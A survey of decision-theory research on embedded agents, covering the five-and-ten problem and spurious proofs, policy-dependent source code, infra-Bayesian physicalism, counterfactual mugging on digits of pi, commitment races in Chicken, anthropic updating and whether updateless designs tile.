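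Oesterheld doubts that there is any fact about whether a physical process implements a particular program, because no test could settle it. Checking how closely the process's results match the program's output isn't enough if the steps of a computation matter to what it experiences. Merge sort and insertion sort, two methods of putting a list in order, always return the same list but go through quite different steps to get there.

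Oesterheld's alternative uses Fallenstein's idea of an l-zombie. The agent adds an imaginary copy of itself to every possible world, cut off from all causes and effects there, and reasons as if it were certainly that copy. The agent therefore exists in every world and never has to rule one out for not containing it. It judges each action by what choosing it would be evidence for. A world with no similar agents may keep a high probability, but the agent's choice gives little evidence about what happens there, so that world hardly affects the comparison between actions. A CDT agent couldn't use this method, because the imaginary copy doesn't cause anything.

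Dai commented that UDT already worked this way, since a UDT agent doesn't first have to establish that it is present in a world. But the method has a drawback in One Button Per World. Oesterheld's agent never rules out world 2, so it never presses the button, even if agent 2 very obviously runs some other program. Oesterheld thought that not updating on one's own existence was often counterintuitive, and hadn't decided what to make of the theory.

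### Cutting the agent out of the world

A UDT agent still has to know which parts of a world depend on its output. Leong's treatment of the hitchhiker starts from a world with a hole where the traveller's decision rule should go. In discussing that treatment with Leong, Nesov described how an agent might make the hole for itself in two steps.

1. The agent searches each world it cares about for instances of itself and removes them all. What remains is a "dependence", a description of the world with blanks in it. The agent hasn't yet considered what it will do.
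2. The agent puts a candidate response into the blanks, or a whole policy if it expects an input, and works out what follows.

In the hitchhiker problem, the driver's forecast always equals the traveller's response, so a search for the traveller finds the forecast too. Writing "pay" in both blanks gets the traveller home, and writing "refuse" in both leaves him in the desert. Neither case contains a contradiction, because the description no longer includes a program that would have returned something else. Perfect predictors therefore cause no difficulty, but Nesov expected trouble from predictors too weak to be equivalent to the agent.

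Leong accepted the answer but still wanted to know what a real traveller with "refuse" in both blanks would be like. Nesov was more worried about the agent's search for instances of itself. Suppose the agent counts something as an instance of itself if it always gives the same output as the agent. A deterministic agent that faces one question and will answer "No" is then equivalent to anything that outputs "No", including a slip of paper with the word on it. To imagine answering "Yes", the agent would have to imagine every "No" in the world turning into "Yes". If a sign by a frozen lake reads "Is the ice safe? No", the agent would conclude that its own "Yes" changes the sign.

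Nesov calls these "spurious dependencies". Full equivalence is probably too strict a test, since it excludes close but imperfect models of the agent, but it still admits the slip of paper. The search wouldn't find such matches in some circumstances, presumably because an agent can't prove that the slip shares its answer before working out what that answer is. Nesov thought this protection was flimsy. A better test might consider how the agent proves that something is equivalent to it, but Nesov didn't say which proofs should count.

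Someone who writes down a decision problem has usually already identified the agent and worked out what would happen if it acted otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can ask how different agents would fare in a problem has divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the task. An embedded agent has to make this division from inside the world, where it can't observe how the world would respond to a different agent.

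### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own program can go wrong even when no copy or predictor is involved. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, so it should take the $10. To compare the bills, it has to consider taking each one. But if it can work out which bill it will take, it has to reason about taking the other while knowing that it won't.

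An agent can't use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate an act it is certain it won't take. The probability of a result B given an act A is P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't do A, both the numerator and the denominator are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

An agent that reasons by proof always gets an answer, but the answer can be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and the code of its universe. The universe pays out $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

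It seems that no such proof could exist. Yet if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. If □P stands for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument is as follows.

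1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent searches long enough to find a proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In classical logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable. The agent's own proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it can prove this.
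5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Nothing here is inconsistent. "If I take the $10, I get $0" would be false if the agent took the $10, but because of the proof, the agent takes the $5. The statement is therefore true, even though relying on it leaves the agent with $5 less. More thought won't help, because the proof is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call it a "spurious proof", and use "spurious counterfactual" for the same kind of mistake in agents that don't reason by proof.

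They admit that this agent's design is slightly rigged, since it takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 otherwise. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both acts lead to and take the better one. Its choice then depends on its search order. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes more complicated. Suppose somebody replaces the universe's code with a convoluted program that provably pays the same amounts. A genuine proof now has to work through that program, but a spurious one can skip it, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

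### Doubt and random exploration

No real agent can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This uncertainty doesn't always prevent the spurious proof. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument conditional on facing it.

Doubt gives every act a probability above zero, which removes the division by zero, but the resulting expectations may be absurd. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent is confident that it nearly always takes the left path. It might take the right path if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Say that the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and insanity subtracts 100. If the agent goes right only when a ray has hit it, its expected value given that it goes right is −90. It therefore goes left unless a ray hits it, which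 keeps that expectation accurate. An EDT agent makes a similar mistake in Soares's example with $1 and $100 after somebody tells it about the ray, but this agent makes the mistake because of its own habit alone.

The agent could instead try things out through epsilon-exploration, taking each act at random with some small probability ε. Over many similar choices it will sometimes take the $10 and find that it gets $10. The agent mustn't be able to foresee when it will explore. If it could, it might prove things about its other choices just as before, or treat exploration as a special case that is irrelevant to its ordinary behaviour. One way to keep exploration unpredictable is a rule that the agent does something else whenever it becomes too sure what it will do.

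Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a regular policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. A guard who steals once at random may profit, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted the theft or may see no point in punishing a random act. The guard would then learn that stealing is profitable. But if an applicant's regular policy is to steal, the interviewer won't trust them enough to hire them.

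In Nesov's terms, this world has two blanks, one for the guard's act and one for the interviewer's forecast of it. A random theft changes only the act, while a decision to become a thief also changes the forecast, so the guard can't learn the results of that decision from any number of random thefts.

### Different acts, different source code

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor doubts that anyone can give a good account of worlds where an agent's code returns a different action from the one it actually returns, because reasoning about such worlds eventually leads to a contradiction. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A. It feels free to do X or Y, and does X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X in that situation. If the robot still believes that it could have done Y, it seems to believe in a possible world where A returns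 Y. That world is logically incoherent, as a world where 7 × 9 is 42 would be.

One alternative is "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what must follow from doing X and from doing Y, and choose the act with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it did X, every statement beginning "if I did Y" is trivially true and uninformative. Two agents with different knowledge may therefore disagree about which acts were open to a third, which makes it hard for them to judge whether it chose well. The approach also doesn't prevent spurious proofs. An agent that becomes sure of its act too early will believe that any other act leads to disaster.

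Taylor came to prefer the other alternative, "policy-dependent source code", on which two different policies can't come from the same program. If the robot had done Y on seeing code A, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, perhaps B, and it wouldn't have seen A. The world where it does Y is then an ordinary possible world in which somebody wrote another program. This fits UDT, because the supposition is about the robot's whole policy, and the robot's observations depend on that policy.

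Taylor argues that this also blocks the spurious proof, which relies on a particular program taking the $5. An agent that supposes it takes the $10 also supposes that it has a different program, so the proof no longer produces a contradiction. The agent can then consider what taking the $10 would bring.

The answer depends on what else is different in that world. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have had a reason to write B, and that reason would have had causes too. Taylor accepts that the differences run backwards in time until they reach a random event, a different starting state of the universe or different laws of physics. Abram Demski objected that such a world may be too unlike the real one to be a good guide. Suppose an agent has played a version of the five-and-ten problem many times and has learned that going left always pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate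 going right, it has to imagine a self that goes right despite this experience. A world that produces such a self may be strange enough that going right pays 100.

Demski developed this into a possible failure, sketching how such an agent might reason because Taylor hadn't specified a decision procedure. In the sketch, some selves have a built-in exception, such as "go right if I have gone right in no more than a tenth of my turns". If one in ten of the worlds containing such selves is very rich, then one of the first ten exceptions or so will probably belong to a self in a rich world. Each time the agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, going right looks like evidence of being that self. The agent therefore never learns to go left more than 90% of the time, and averages about 9.5 a turn instead of the 10 it could have had.

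Taylor answered that the rival view is even stranger, because the agent must imagine that a program built to maximise its winnings works correctly and still goes right when left plainly pays more. Taylor thought it easier to imagine that the program was built to maximise something else, or isn't a maximiser. Demski found the idea more plausible after this argument but still expected the problem to remain. One could limit how much the imagined program differs from the real one by supposing only that its code contains a single special exception. But in a problem called Troll Bridge, a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses it for a stupid reason, and Taylor conceded that a special exception might count as a stupid reason.

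Taylor says the theory isn't worked out yet. The post shows that one can describe the robot's alternatives without incoherent worlds, but it is still only a hope that agents would choose well by imagining them. In the comments, Demski suggests treating conditional probability as a basic quantity instead of defining it as a ratio. The agent can then have a sensible value for the probability of B given A even when A has probability zero. Demski claims that a procedure much like EDT could then avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, but the comment doesn't include a proof.

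### Which programs is the world running?

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives a mathematical theory of both how an agent locates itself in the world and how it considers acting otherwise. It starts from a weakness in agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses have to predict the agent's own inputs. If those inputs are pixels from a camera, the laws of physics aren't enough to predict them. A hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" that pick out the camera and translate the state of the universe into pixels.

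In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes an agent whose camera is covered by a towel, so every pixel goes black. The agent might wonder whether the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this, because a towel on a camera is a complicated and unimportant arrangement of matter. But for an agent that describes everything in terms of its inputs, "all pixels black" is a very simple condition, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics.

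A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from no particular viewpoint. Each is a joint belief about the physical world and about what every program outputs. The agent knows its own program and looks for places where the universe runs it. Kosoy and Appel test for this by asking whether the physical world would be different if the program returned something else. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines its program receiving the input "red room" and raising the left hand, then receiving the same input and raising the right. If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in each case, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the program on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room.

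The test also allows for degrees. Take a program that returns 0 or 1, and let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to physical states in the two cases. If the agent is completely uncertain about the output, the probability that the universe runs the program is at least

½ Σ_x |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|.

For example, if a lamp is on with probability 0.9 when the program returns 1 and 0.2 when it returns 0, and nothing else differs, the sum is 0.7.

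By this test, Nesov's slip of paper isn't an instance of the agent if, under the agent's hypothesis, the slip would read "No" whatever the agent's program returned. A good predictor's forecast would change with what the program returned, so it does reveal an instance. The agent still needs a hypothesis that gets these dependencies right. To find one, Kosoy's agent starts with a preference for simple hypotheses and uses evidence to narrow them down.

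The test makes sense only if the agent leaves the program's output open, because an agent that is sure of the output has no second case to compare. Kosoy and Appel find that, with ordinary probabilities, nearly every program counts as always running. They therefore use Knightian uncertainty, in which an agent works with a set of probability distributions, doesn't say which is likelier, and judges each policy by its worst expected result. To consider an act, the agent keeps only the distributions in which its program returns that act. The set leaves the agent's choice open from the start, so the agent should never face the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem.

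*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates what it takes for the universe not to run a computation. If it never computes 7 × 9, then nobody has ever entered the sum in a working calculator, done it in their head or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Partial knowledge doesn't require running the full computation. One can be fairly sure that a certain person would dislike being kissed in a thunderstorm without computing that person's full experience. This suggests an answer to the dispute over l-zombies, since an exact forecast of how someone would respond would run them, but a rough one needn't. Oesterheld's doubt about whether facts about what the universe computes are objective remains. Kosoy and Appel observe that a hypothesis can make a fact count as known to the universe just by asserting it, and they leave the question open.

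### False memories and extra copies

A physicalist agent and a standard UDT agent take responsibility for different instances of themselves. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of an agent and gives it invented memories. UDT counts the copy's response like any other. Kosoy and Appel count a response only if the universe has also run the agent's program on every earlier stage of the history that the copy remembers, and the program returned the acts that the copy remembers. So a copy still counts if it sees a simulated full box after a genuine past, but not if it remembers choices the agent never made. Kosoy and Appel exclude false memories because an agent can't learn from experience unless it trusts its own memory. As a result, the agent will overlook a predictor that tests it by giving it a false past.

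They call this definition tentative. Their one supporting result is that the definition depends only on how a policy responds to possible inputs, and ignores impossible inputs in which the agent remembers doing something its policy wouldn't have done.

The number of copies doesn't matter either, though thirding depends on it. Kosoy imagines two servers in separate rooms running the same AI, then the same servers side by side, then one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one, and concludes that the universe either runs the program on a given input or doesn't.

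Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory evaluates policies the same way the ordinary theory does when the agent is cleanly separated from its environment. The two theories can disagree when somebody simulates a selfish agent to learn how it would respond in another branch. The simulation is a real run of the agent's program, so the agent may count what happens to the simulated self as happening to itself.

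The 2021 version also had an awkward restriction on what an agent could want. It could show that the universe was running certain programs, but never that the universe wasn't running others, so an agent had to regard more computation as at least as good as less. The destruction of everything was always the worst outcome, and a selfish agent could never be worse off for having another copy, however miserable. Ogren removes the restriction with a new definition that makes it possible to show that some programs aren't running. The new definition lacks one convenient property of the old one, so an agent that narrows its beliefs may now have to consider possibilities it had previously excluded.

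According to Ogren, the largest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Nobody has yet proved a bound on how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns what its world is like. The existing theorems show that the definitions are consistent with each other and agree with older theory in simple cases, but they don't show that an agent could learn to find itself in a world like ours.

### Treating oneself as somebody else

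People don't seem to have trouble with the five-and-ten problem. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might say "I'd have to be blind", but they still see that they would end up with less money. Demski and Garrabrant take this as a sign that people do something when they make decisions that formal theories haven't captured.

A 2026 proposal starts from a similar observation about cooking. A cook gives almost no probability to putting a hand on the hot stove, yet has a detailed idea of what that would be like. The probability is so low because this idea leads the cook to wear gloves and turn off the heat. Under the proposal, an agent could imagine its own unchosen acts as if they belonged to another agent, using the same abilities it uses to predict other people. We may already treat our future selves this way. Someone who sets an alarm clock guesses how sleepy their future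 self will be, as if predicting another person, and may feel guilty towards an earlier self for staying up late.

This would help in the five-and-ten problem. The agent may be able to prove that it won't take the $10, but it can't prove the same about a stranger in its position, so it can see that the stranger would get $10 by taking it. But the proposal doesn't include an algorithm, and by its own account it replaces the original difficulty with the question of how an agent comes to think of anything as external. It cites a result that an agent's selves at different times can coordinate as players in a reputation game, but that result depends on its own assumptions and concerns selves that will really exist.

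The proposal would still have to explain how the would-be security guard knows that the interviewer's forecast depends on the guard's own decision about stealing. If the guard imagines a stranger who steals, the guard also has to decide whether the interviewer has foreseen the theft. A thief who fools the interviewer does well, but one who doesn't never gets the job. The guard can't tell which thief to imagine without already knowing that the forecast depends on the decision.

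## When should an agent treat what it sees as settled?

An embedded agent keeps learning from its observations and its own calculations. Under UDT, it still chooses by the beliefs it had before it learned any of this, which can lose it money. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent that has paid Omega $100 because a coin landed tails. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so the second payment looks as good as the first.

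If Omega tossed a new coin every week, an agent that paid would soon come out ahead. With a single toss, an agent that sees tails and keeps paying loses $5,200 a year and never wins anything. Its only reason to pay is that the same policy would have earned it $10,000 a week on heads. That may be reason enough if its prior correctly treated the coin as fair. But a UDT agent's prior also determines how it responds to evidence, so an agent with a poor prior can keep following a poor policy however much evidence it sees.

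### Learning and bargaining

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) argues that this dependence on the prior is especially dangerous when agents bargain. He is responding to people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 0 if both swerve, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 in a crash.

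A driver who watches the opponent and then picks the best response never crashes. But an opponent who foresees this will go straight, so the careful driver swerves and gets −1. The driver could instead commit to going straight before learning anything about the opponent. If the opponent swerves with probability q, committing has an expected payoff of 11q − 10, which is better than −1 when q is above 9/11, or about 82%. Two drivers who are each 95% sure that the other will swerve will therefore both commit, and both will lose 10.

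More thought might have corrected the drivers' beliefs. But a driver who thinks about the opponent may learn that the opponent has already committed, and can then only swerve or crash. So each driver has a reason to commit before thinking much, a situation forum writers call a commitment race.

Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness never requires an agent to stay ignorant. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so the information can't harm it. Soto agreed, but said the past self still has to decide which information each later act can depend on, and may decide badly. The agent also can't learn everything first and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned.

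Another reader suggested sometimes going straight even against an opponent who is certain to go straight. If a driver does this with probability r, the opponent gets 1 − 11r on average. Any r above 1/11 leaves the opponent worse off than if both had swerved, so an opponent who foresees it has no reason to bully. Soto liked the idea but pointed out that the opponent may have a different notion of fairness, and may punish drivers whose notion differs too much from its own.

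A third reader would let agents update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still take one box in Newcomb's problem. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information and worries that other agents would exploit agents that drew one. The reader was willing to accept some losses for a simpler theory.

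The problem may be small in practice, since most agents might judge most kinds of thinking to be safe. But Soto doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove it, because the opponents become more intelligent too, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself.

### Possibilities the prior left out

An agent's prior gives probabilities only to possibilities the agent has thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do if it commits to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that would have led it to choose a different one. In one of their examples, Alice hasn't considered that a predictor might be "Crazy". Once she does, *Open-minded updatelessness* recommends that she judge her commitments not by her old prior but by the prior she should have had if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now.

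No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega, illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent plans to pay Omega and thinks of No-mega only after Omega asks for the money. It then decides that it should have given No-mega a prior probability of 0.4. Under this revised prior it should refuse, because paying is the better policy only if that probability is below about 0.33. If it had settled on 0.1 instead, it would still pay. In both cases, unlike an agent that updated, it still gives heads and tails equal weight even though it knows the coin landed tails.

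A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* mentions a second reason for revising a prior: the agent has thought further about how priors ought to be set. Neither reason determines what the new probabilities should be. The usual arguments for one particular way of updating on evidence support several different rules when philosophers apply them to new possibilities. An agent that has just seen tails could also choose its new probabilities to avoid paying, which would amount to updating on the tails.

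### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

A limited agent can also be unaware of what follows from what it knows. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov (2009) replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit.

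An agent that can't calculate the digit may think odd and even are equally likely, and then a policy of paying is worth the usual $4,950. Once it calculates that the digit is even, it knows that a world where the digit is odd is contradictory, like one where 1 + 1 is 3, rather than just a world that didn't occur.

Whether the agent should pay depends on how much arithmetic its prior already contains. If the prior gives probability p to an even digit, paying is worth

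(1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100.

At p = 0.99 this comes to $1, so the agent pays, but only by a narrow margin. If the prior includes the first 10,000 digits of pi, p is 1 and the agent refuses. An agent is logically updateless if it keeps using a prior that leaves out such results, even after working them out.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), by the forum user cousin_it, gives a reason for wanting this. A "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit should pay, while a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the stupid agent has to write the smart one, it will write an agent that pays. The smart agent would then have to act on a "logical prior" inherited from its creator. An earlier post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), observes that the smart agent would have to keep paying even when the digit looked as obvious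 as 2 + 2 = 4.

The same agent should still calculate the digit if somebody offers it an ordinary bet on it. On a $1 bet at even odds, an agent that guesses gains nothing on average, while one that calculates first gains $1. The workshop's solution was to have the agent choose which program to run next instead of choosing an answer directly. The agent runs a program that pays when it faces Omega, and one that calculates the digit and bets accordingly when it is offered the bet.

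To compare programs, the agent uses a weighted collection of mathematical theories, some of them inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". It samples valid proofs in each theory, with probabilities that depend on their length, and checks what they imply about running each program. This gives definite probabilities even when a theory is inconsistent.

### What would Omega calculate?

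Omega has a similar difficulty, since it has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega runs the agent, the agent calculates 5 and Omega never learns how it responds to an even digit. An agent that pays $100 only when the digit is odd would then pass the test whenever there was a prize and never lose money, so updating on the calculation would be the best policy.

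Nesov therefore has Omega edit the agent's program. Omega replaces the result with "false" wherever the program calculates whether the digit is odd, then checks whether the edited program pays. An agent that pays only when the digit is odd fails this test.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that no objective fact determines what a program would do if 1 were even, or if this digit of pi were even. The answer depends on how Omega makes its edits. An agent that knew Omega's method could rewrite itself to get the right result, so no decision theory would be stable against every possible Omega. Nesov replied that a distant digit of pi is easier to isolate than the fact that 1 is odd, because so little else in the program depends on the digit.

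Dai accepted that a slightly different question has a definite answer. Omega can find out what the agent does if it is told that the digit is even by running the program on that input. This suggests treating the result of a calculation as one more input that may not be real. Dai described an agent that calculates a digit and then considers that Omega may have tampered with the calculation. The agent can't tell whether it is the original or the edited copy, so it doesn't treat the digit as settled, and it pays without having to imagine a world with different arithmetic.

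An agent that could detect the tampering would do even better. *Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests that such an agent should pay only when its beliefs show signs of Omega's edits. It would then win the $10,000 if the digit were odd and keep its $100 if the digit were even, as long as Omega simulated the agent after it had adopted this policy.

Omega could also compare the lengths of proofs, as readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed. If the agent's program plainly instructs it to pay on an even digit, there is a short proof that an even digit leads to payment. A proof that an even digit leads to refusal is much longer, because it has to calculate the real digit and then use the contradiction with the assumption that the digit is even. Omega goes by the shorter proof. This doesn't work for very easy facts, because the contradiction is also easy to reach. But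 an agent that found a fact so easy would have known it beforehand, and would never have wanted to commit to paying.

### Why logical inductors aren't enough

An agent might try to avoid all this by giving probabilities to mathematical statements and then following UDT as usual. Logical inductors, algorithms developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, produce such probabilities. They set them like prices in a market where simple programs trade on mathematical claims, and the prices improve as the programs find and exploit mistakes. An inductor might at first give a probability of one half to the claim that a digit is even, then move close to 0 or 1 once it has had time to calculate.

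Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that this doesn't make an agent updateless. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows a certain bit, b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a much more powerful predictor doesn't know it. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. Suppose the reward is $100. An agent that always takes the $10 averages $10, while one that takes the $5 when b is 0 averages

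0.5 × $110 + 0.5 × $5 = $57.50.

An agent that relies on a logical inductor learns to take the $10 every time, because when b is 0 there is no reward to win, and when b is 1 it is too late to decide what to do when b is 0. Garrabrant compares the better policy to keeping quiet even with no secret to hide, as Alice does with a low card.

With ordinary probabilities, an agent could go back to the prior it had before learning b and use it to choose a policy, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to. Its beliefs don't change by ruling out worlds from a fixed list, and its earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it hasn't yet had time to compute much. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that was uncertain which logical theory was true, which turned out to be different from being updateless about the results of calculations.

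### Updating on one's own existence

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that agents may treat at least their own existence and experiences as settled. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends agents that update on these facts and then follow EDT. One rule for such updates, the self-indication assumption, weights each world by the number of observers in it who have the agent's experience. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, this rule gives heads a probability of 1/3, the answer known as thirding. A minimal rule excludes only worlds where nobody has the experience, which leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

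The main objection is that a set of bets can guarantee that Beauty loses money. Somebody offers her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. The table shows these bets with each margin set at about ten cents.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | Wins $15.20 | Loses $14.90 |
| Waking bet | Loses $19.90 once | Wins $5.10 twice |
| Both bets | Loses $4.70 | Loses $4.70 |

On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and accepts that day's bet. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. As an EDT agent, she also expects to make the same choice at any other awakening, so she counts $10.20 in winnings for tails. The waking bet seems worth 2/3 × $10.20 − 1/3 × $19.90, or about 17 cents, so she accepts that too. Critics say she has counted the extra awakening twice, once in her probabilities and once in her winnings. With the minimal rule, she would value the waking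 bet at −$4.85 and refuse it.

DiGiovanni's defence has five premises.

1. An agent chooses among the acts open to it at the time, and binding itself to a policy is one of those acts.
2. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money, and will bind herself to refuse the waking bet.
3. If she can't, then when she wakes she should act on what she now believes. A loss over the whole series of bets doesn't show that this choice was a mistake.
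4. An agent's beliefs shouldn't depend on its decision theory or on whom it cares about.
5. There are good reasons for updating on one's existence that have nothing to do with betting.

The third premise is that the argument from commitment fails. DiGiovanni supports it with Brian Hedden's view that a person at different times is like several people. Two people can each act sensibly and still bring about a result that is bad for both. On this view, someone who can commit to paying Omega should do so, but someone who first hears of the game after the toss should refuse to pay.

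As for the fourth premise, Beauty faces a sure loss only if she follows EDT and cares equally about what she wins at each awakening. If she avoided the loss by changing her beliefs, she would have to change her opinion of how a coin had landed whenever she became less confident in EDT or more selfish. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where beliefs work like this. The minimal rule doesn't always prevent sure losses either, since agents may make the same choice without being in exactly the same situation.

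For the fifth, suppose a world has N observers, n of whom see what the agent sees. If the agent is equally likely to be any of them, then

P(agent sees this | world) = P(agent exists | world) × n/N.

If the agent's chance of existing is proportional to N, N cancels and leaves a quantity proportional to n, which gives the self-indication assumption. If the agent was bound to exist in either world, the share n/N matters instead. But someone who thinks they could only have been the observer they are will reject the equal chances and may prefer the minimal rule. One critic complained that the post gives no argument against doing so, and DiGiovanni only calls the equal chances plausible.

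Dai had a different doubt. An agent that expects its later selves to update and act against its present wishes has a reason to make itself updateless now. Most agents at most times would then descend from agents that had done this, and Dai found it strange that updating could be the correct way to reason if hardly any agent did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors committed them not to, and that he is under no such commitment.

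Dai then asked which prior a person should go back to. Someone who becomes updateless today might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen, with an earlier prior, if they had known about UDT. Their ignorance at fifteen looks like a historical accident, which they could correct by acting as if they had made the resolution then. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct, because the earlier viewpoint is no longer his. But he and Dai agreed that people don't run a precise decision theory that could answer the question. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over them.

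### Choosing how much to disregard

Nesov treats how much to disregard as a separate choice. An agent that sets aside some of what it knows is in effect taking advice from a more ignorant agent. If the adviser knows too much, it will no longer care about the cases that the agent wants to coordinate with. If it knows too little, it can't work out a policy in time, or may no longer be able to say what the agent wants.

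Nesov suggests that the adviser should know whatever the parties know about each other and know that they share. He calls it an adjudicator because it belongs to all of them. In the hitchhiker problem, the traveller and the driver know the price of the ride and the danger of the desert. An adjudicator that knows only this much would tell the traveller to pay, and the traveller can follow that advice once he is in town. The traveller would share different knowledge with other parties, so he would need a different adjudicator with them. This is less demanding than finding one correct prior for every purpose, but Nesov leaves open how an agent should pick its adjudicators, and a bad choice could do as much harm as a bad prior.

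What an agent should disregard also depends on the predictor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a counterfactual mugging with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Omega asks for $10 on tails and may give $100 on heads. Before the real toss, Omega lets the agent watch several practice tosses.

Suppose that on heads Omega asks what the agent would have done on tails after the same practice tosses. The agent should then use the practice tosses to estimate the chance of tails, and pay only if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten tails in ten practice tosses the estimate is 11/12, so it should refuse. Now suppose Omega instead gives the reward with a probability equal to the agent's average chance of paying across all the practice results it might have seen. Paying after any particular result then raises the expected reward by $50 (0.5 × $100)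 times that result's probability, and the expected cost by at most $10 times that probability, so the agent should pay even after ten tails.

In both versions, the agent treats the practice tosses just as Omega does. More generally, an agent can treat an observation as settled if its response to that observation hardly affects how likely each possible observation is, or how well things go after the others. Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat the results of calculations the same way, so that a terrible logical prior would do less damage. But they don't yet have a satisfactory account of what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. The observation could be the agent's complete list of beliefs, but a statement of the whole list is longer than any statement a logical inductor has so far assigned a probability to.

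### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will often stop using CDT. UDT seems to avoid this because it already recommends what an agent would have committed to, but according to Demski and colleagues, nobody had published a proof. They say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design never strictly prefers to change it.

An agent using UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, has no reason to prefer rewriting itself if its reward depends only on how it behaves, and not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. This follows because any policy that involves rewriting has an equivalent that behaves identically without it, and the two are worth the same.

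This is a weak test of trust because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to rely on a later decision. A realistic agent can't work out all its future choices in advance. UDT 1.0 is a better model of such an agent because it decides one response at a time, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in Dai's copying game. The agent would then gain by changing its design.

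Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such failures don't occur, and that each rewrite determines only one later response. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not what it will choose. In their proof, forcing a later response is worth no more than the best combination of a present act and a later response. The agent trusts its later self to choose the response in that combination, so it can do at least as well by leaving the later choice alone.

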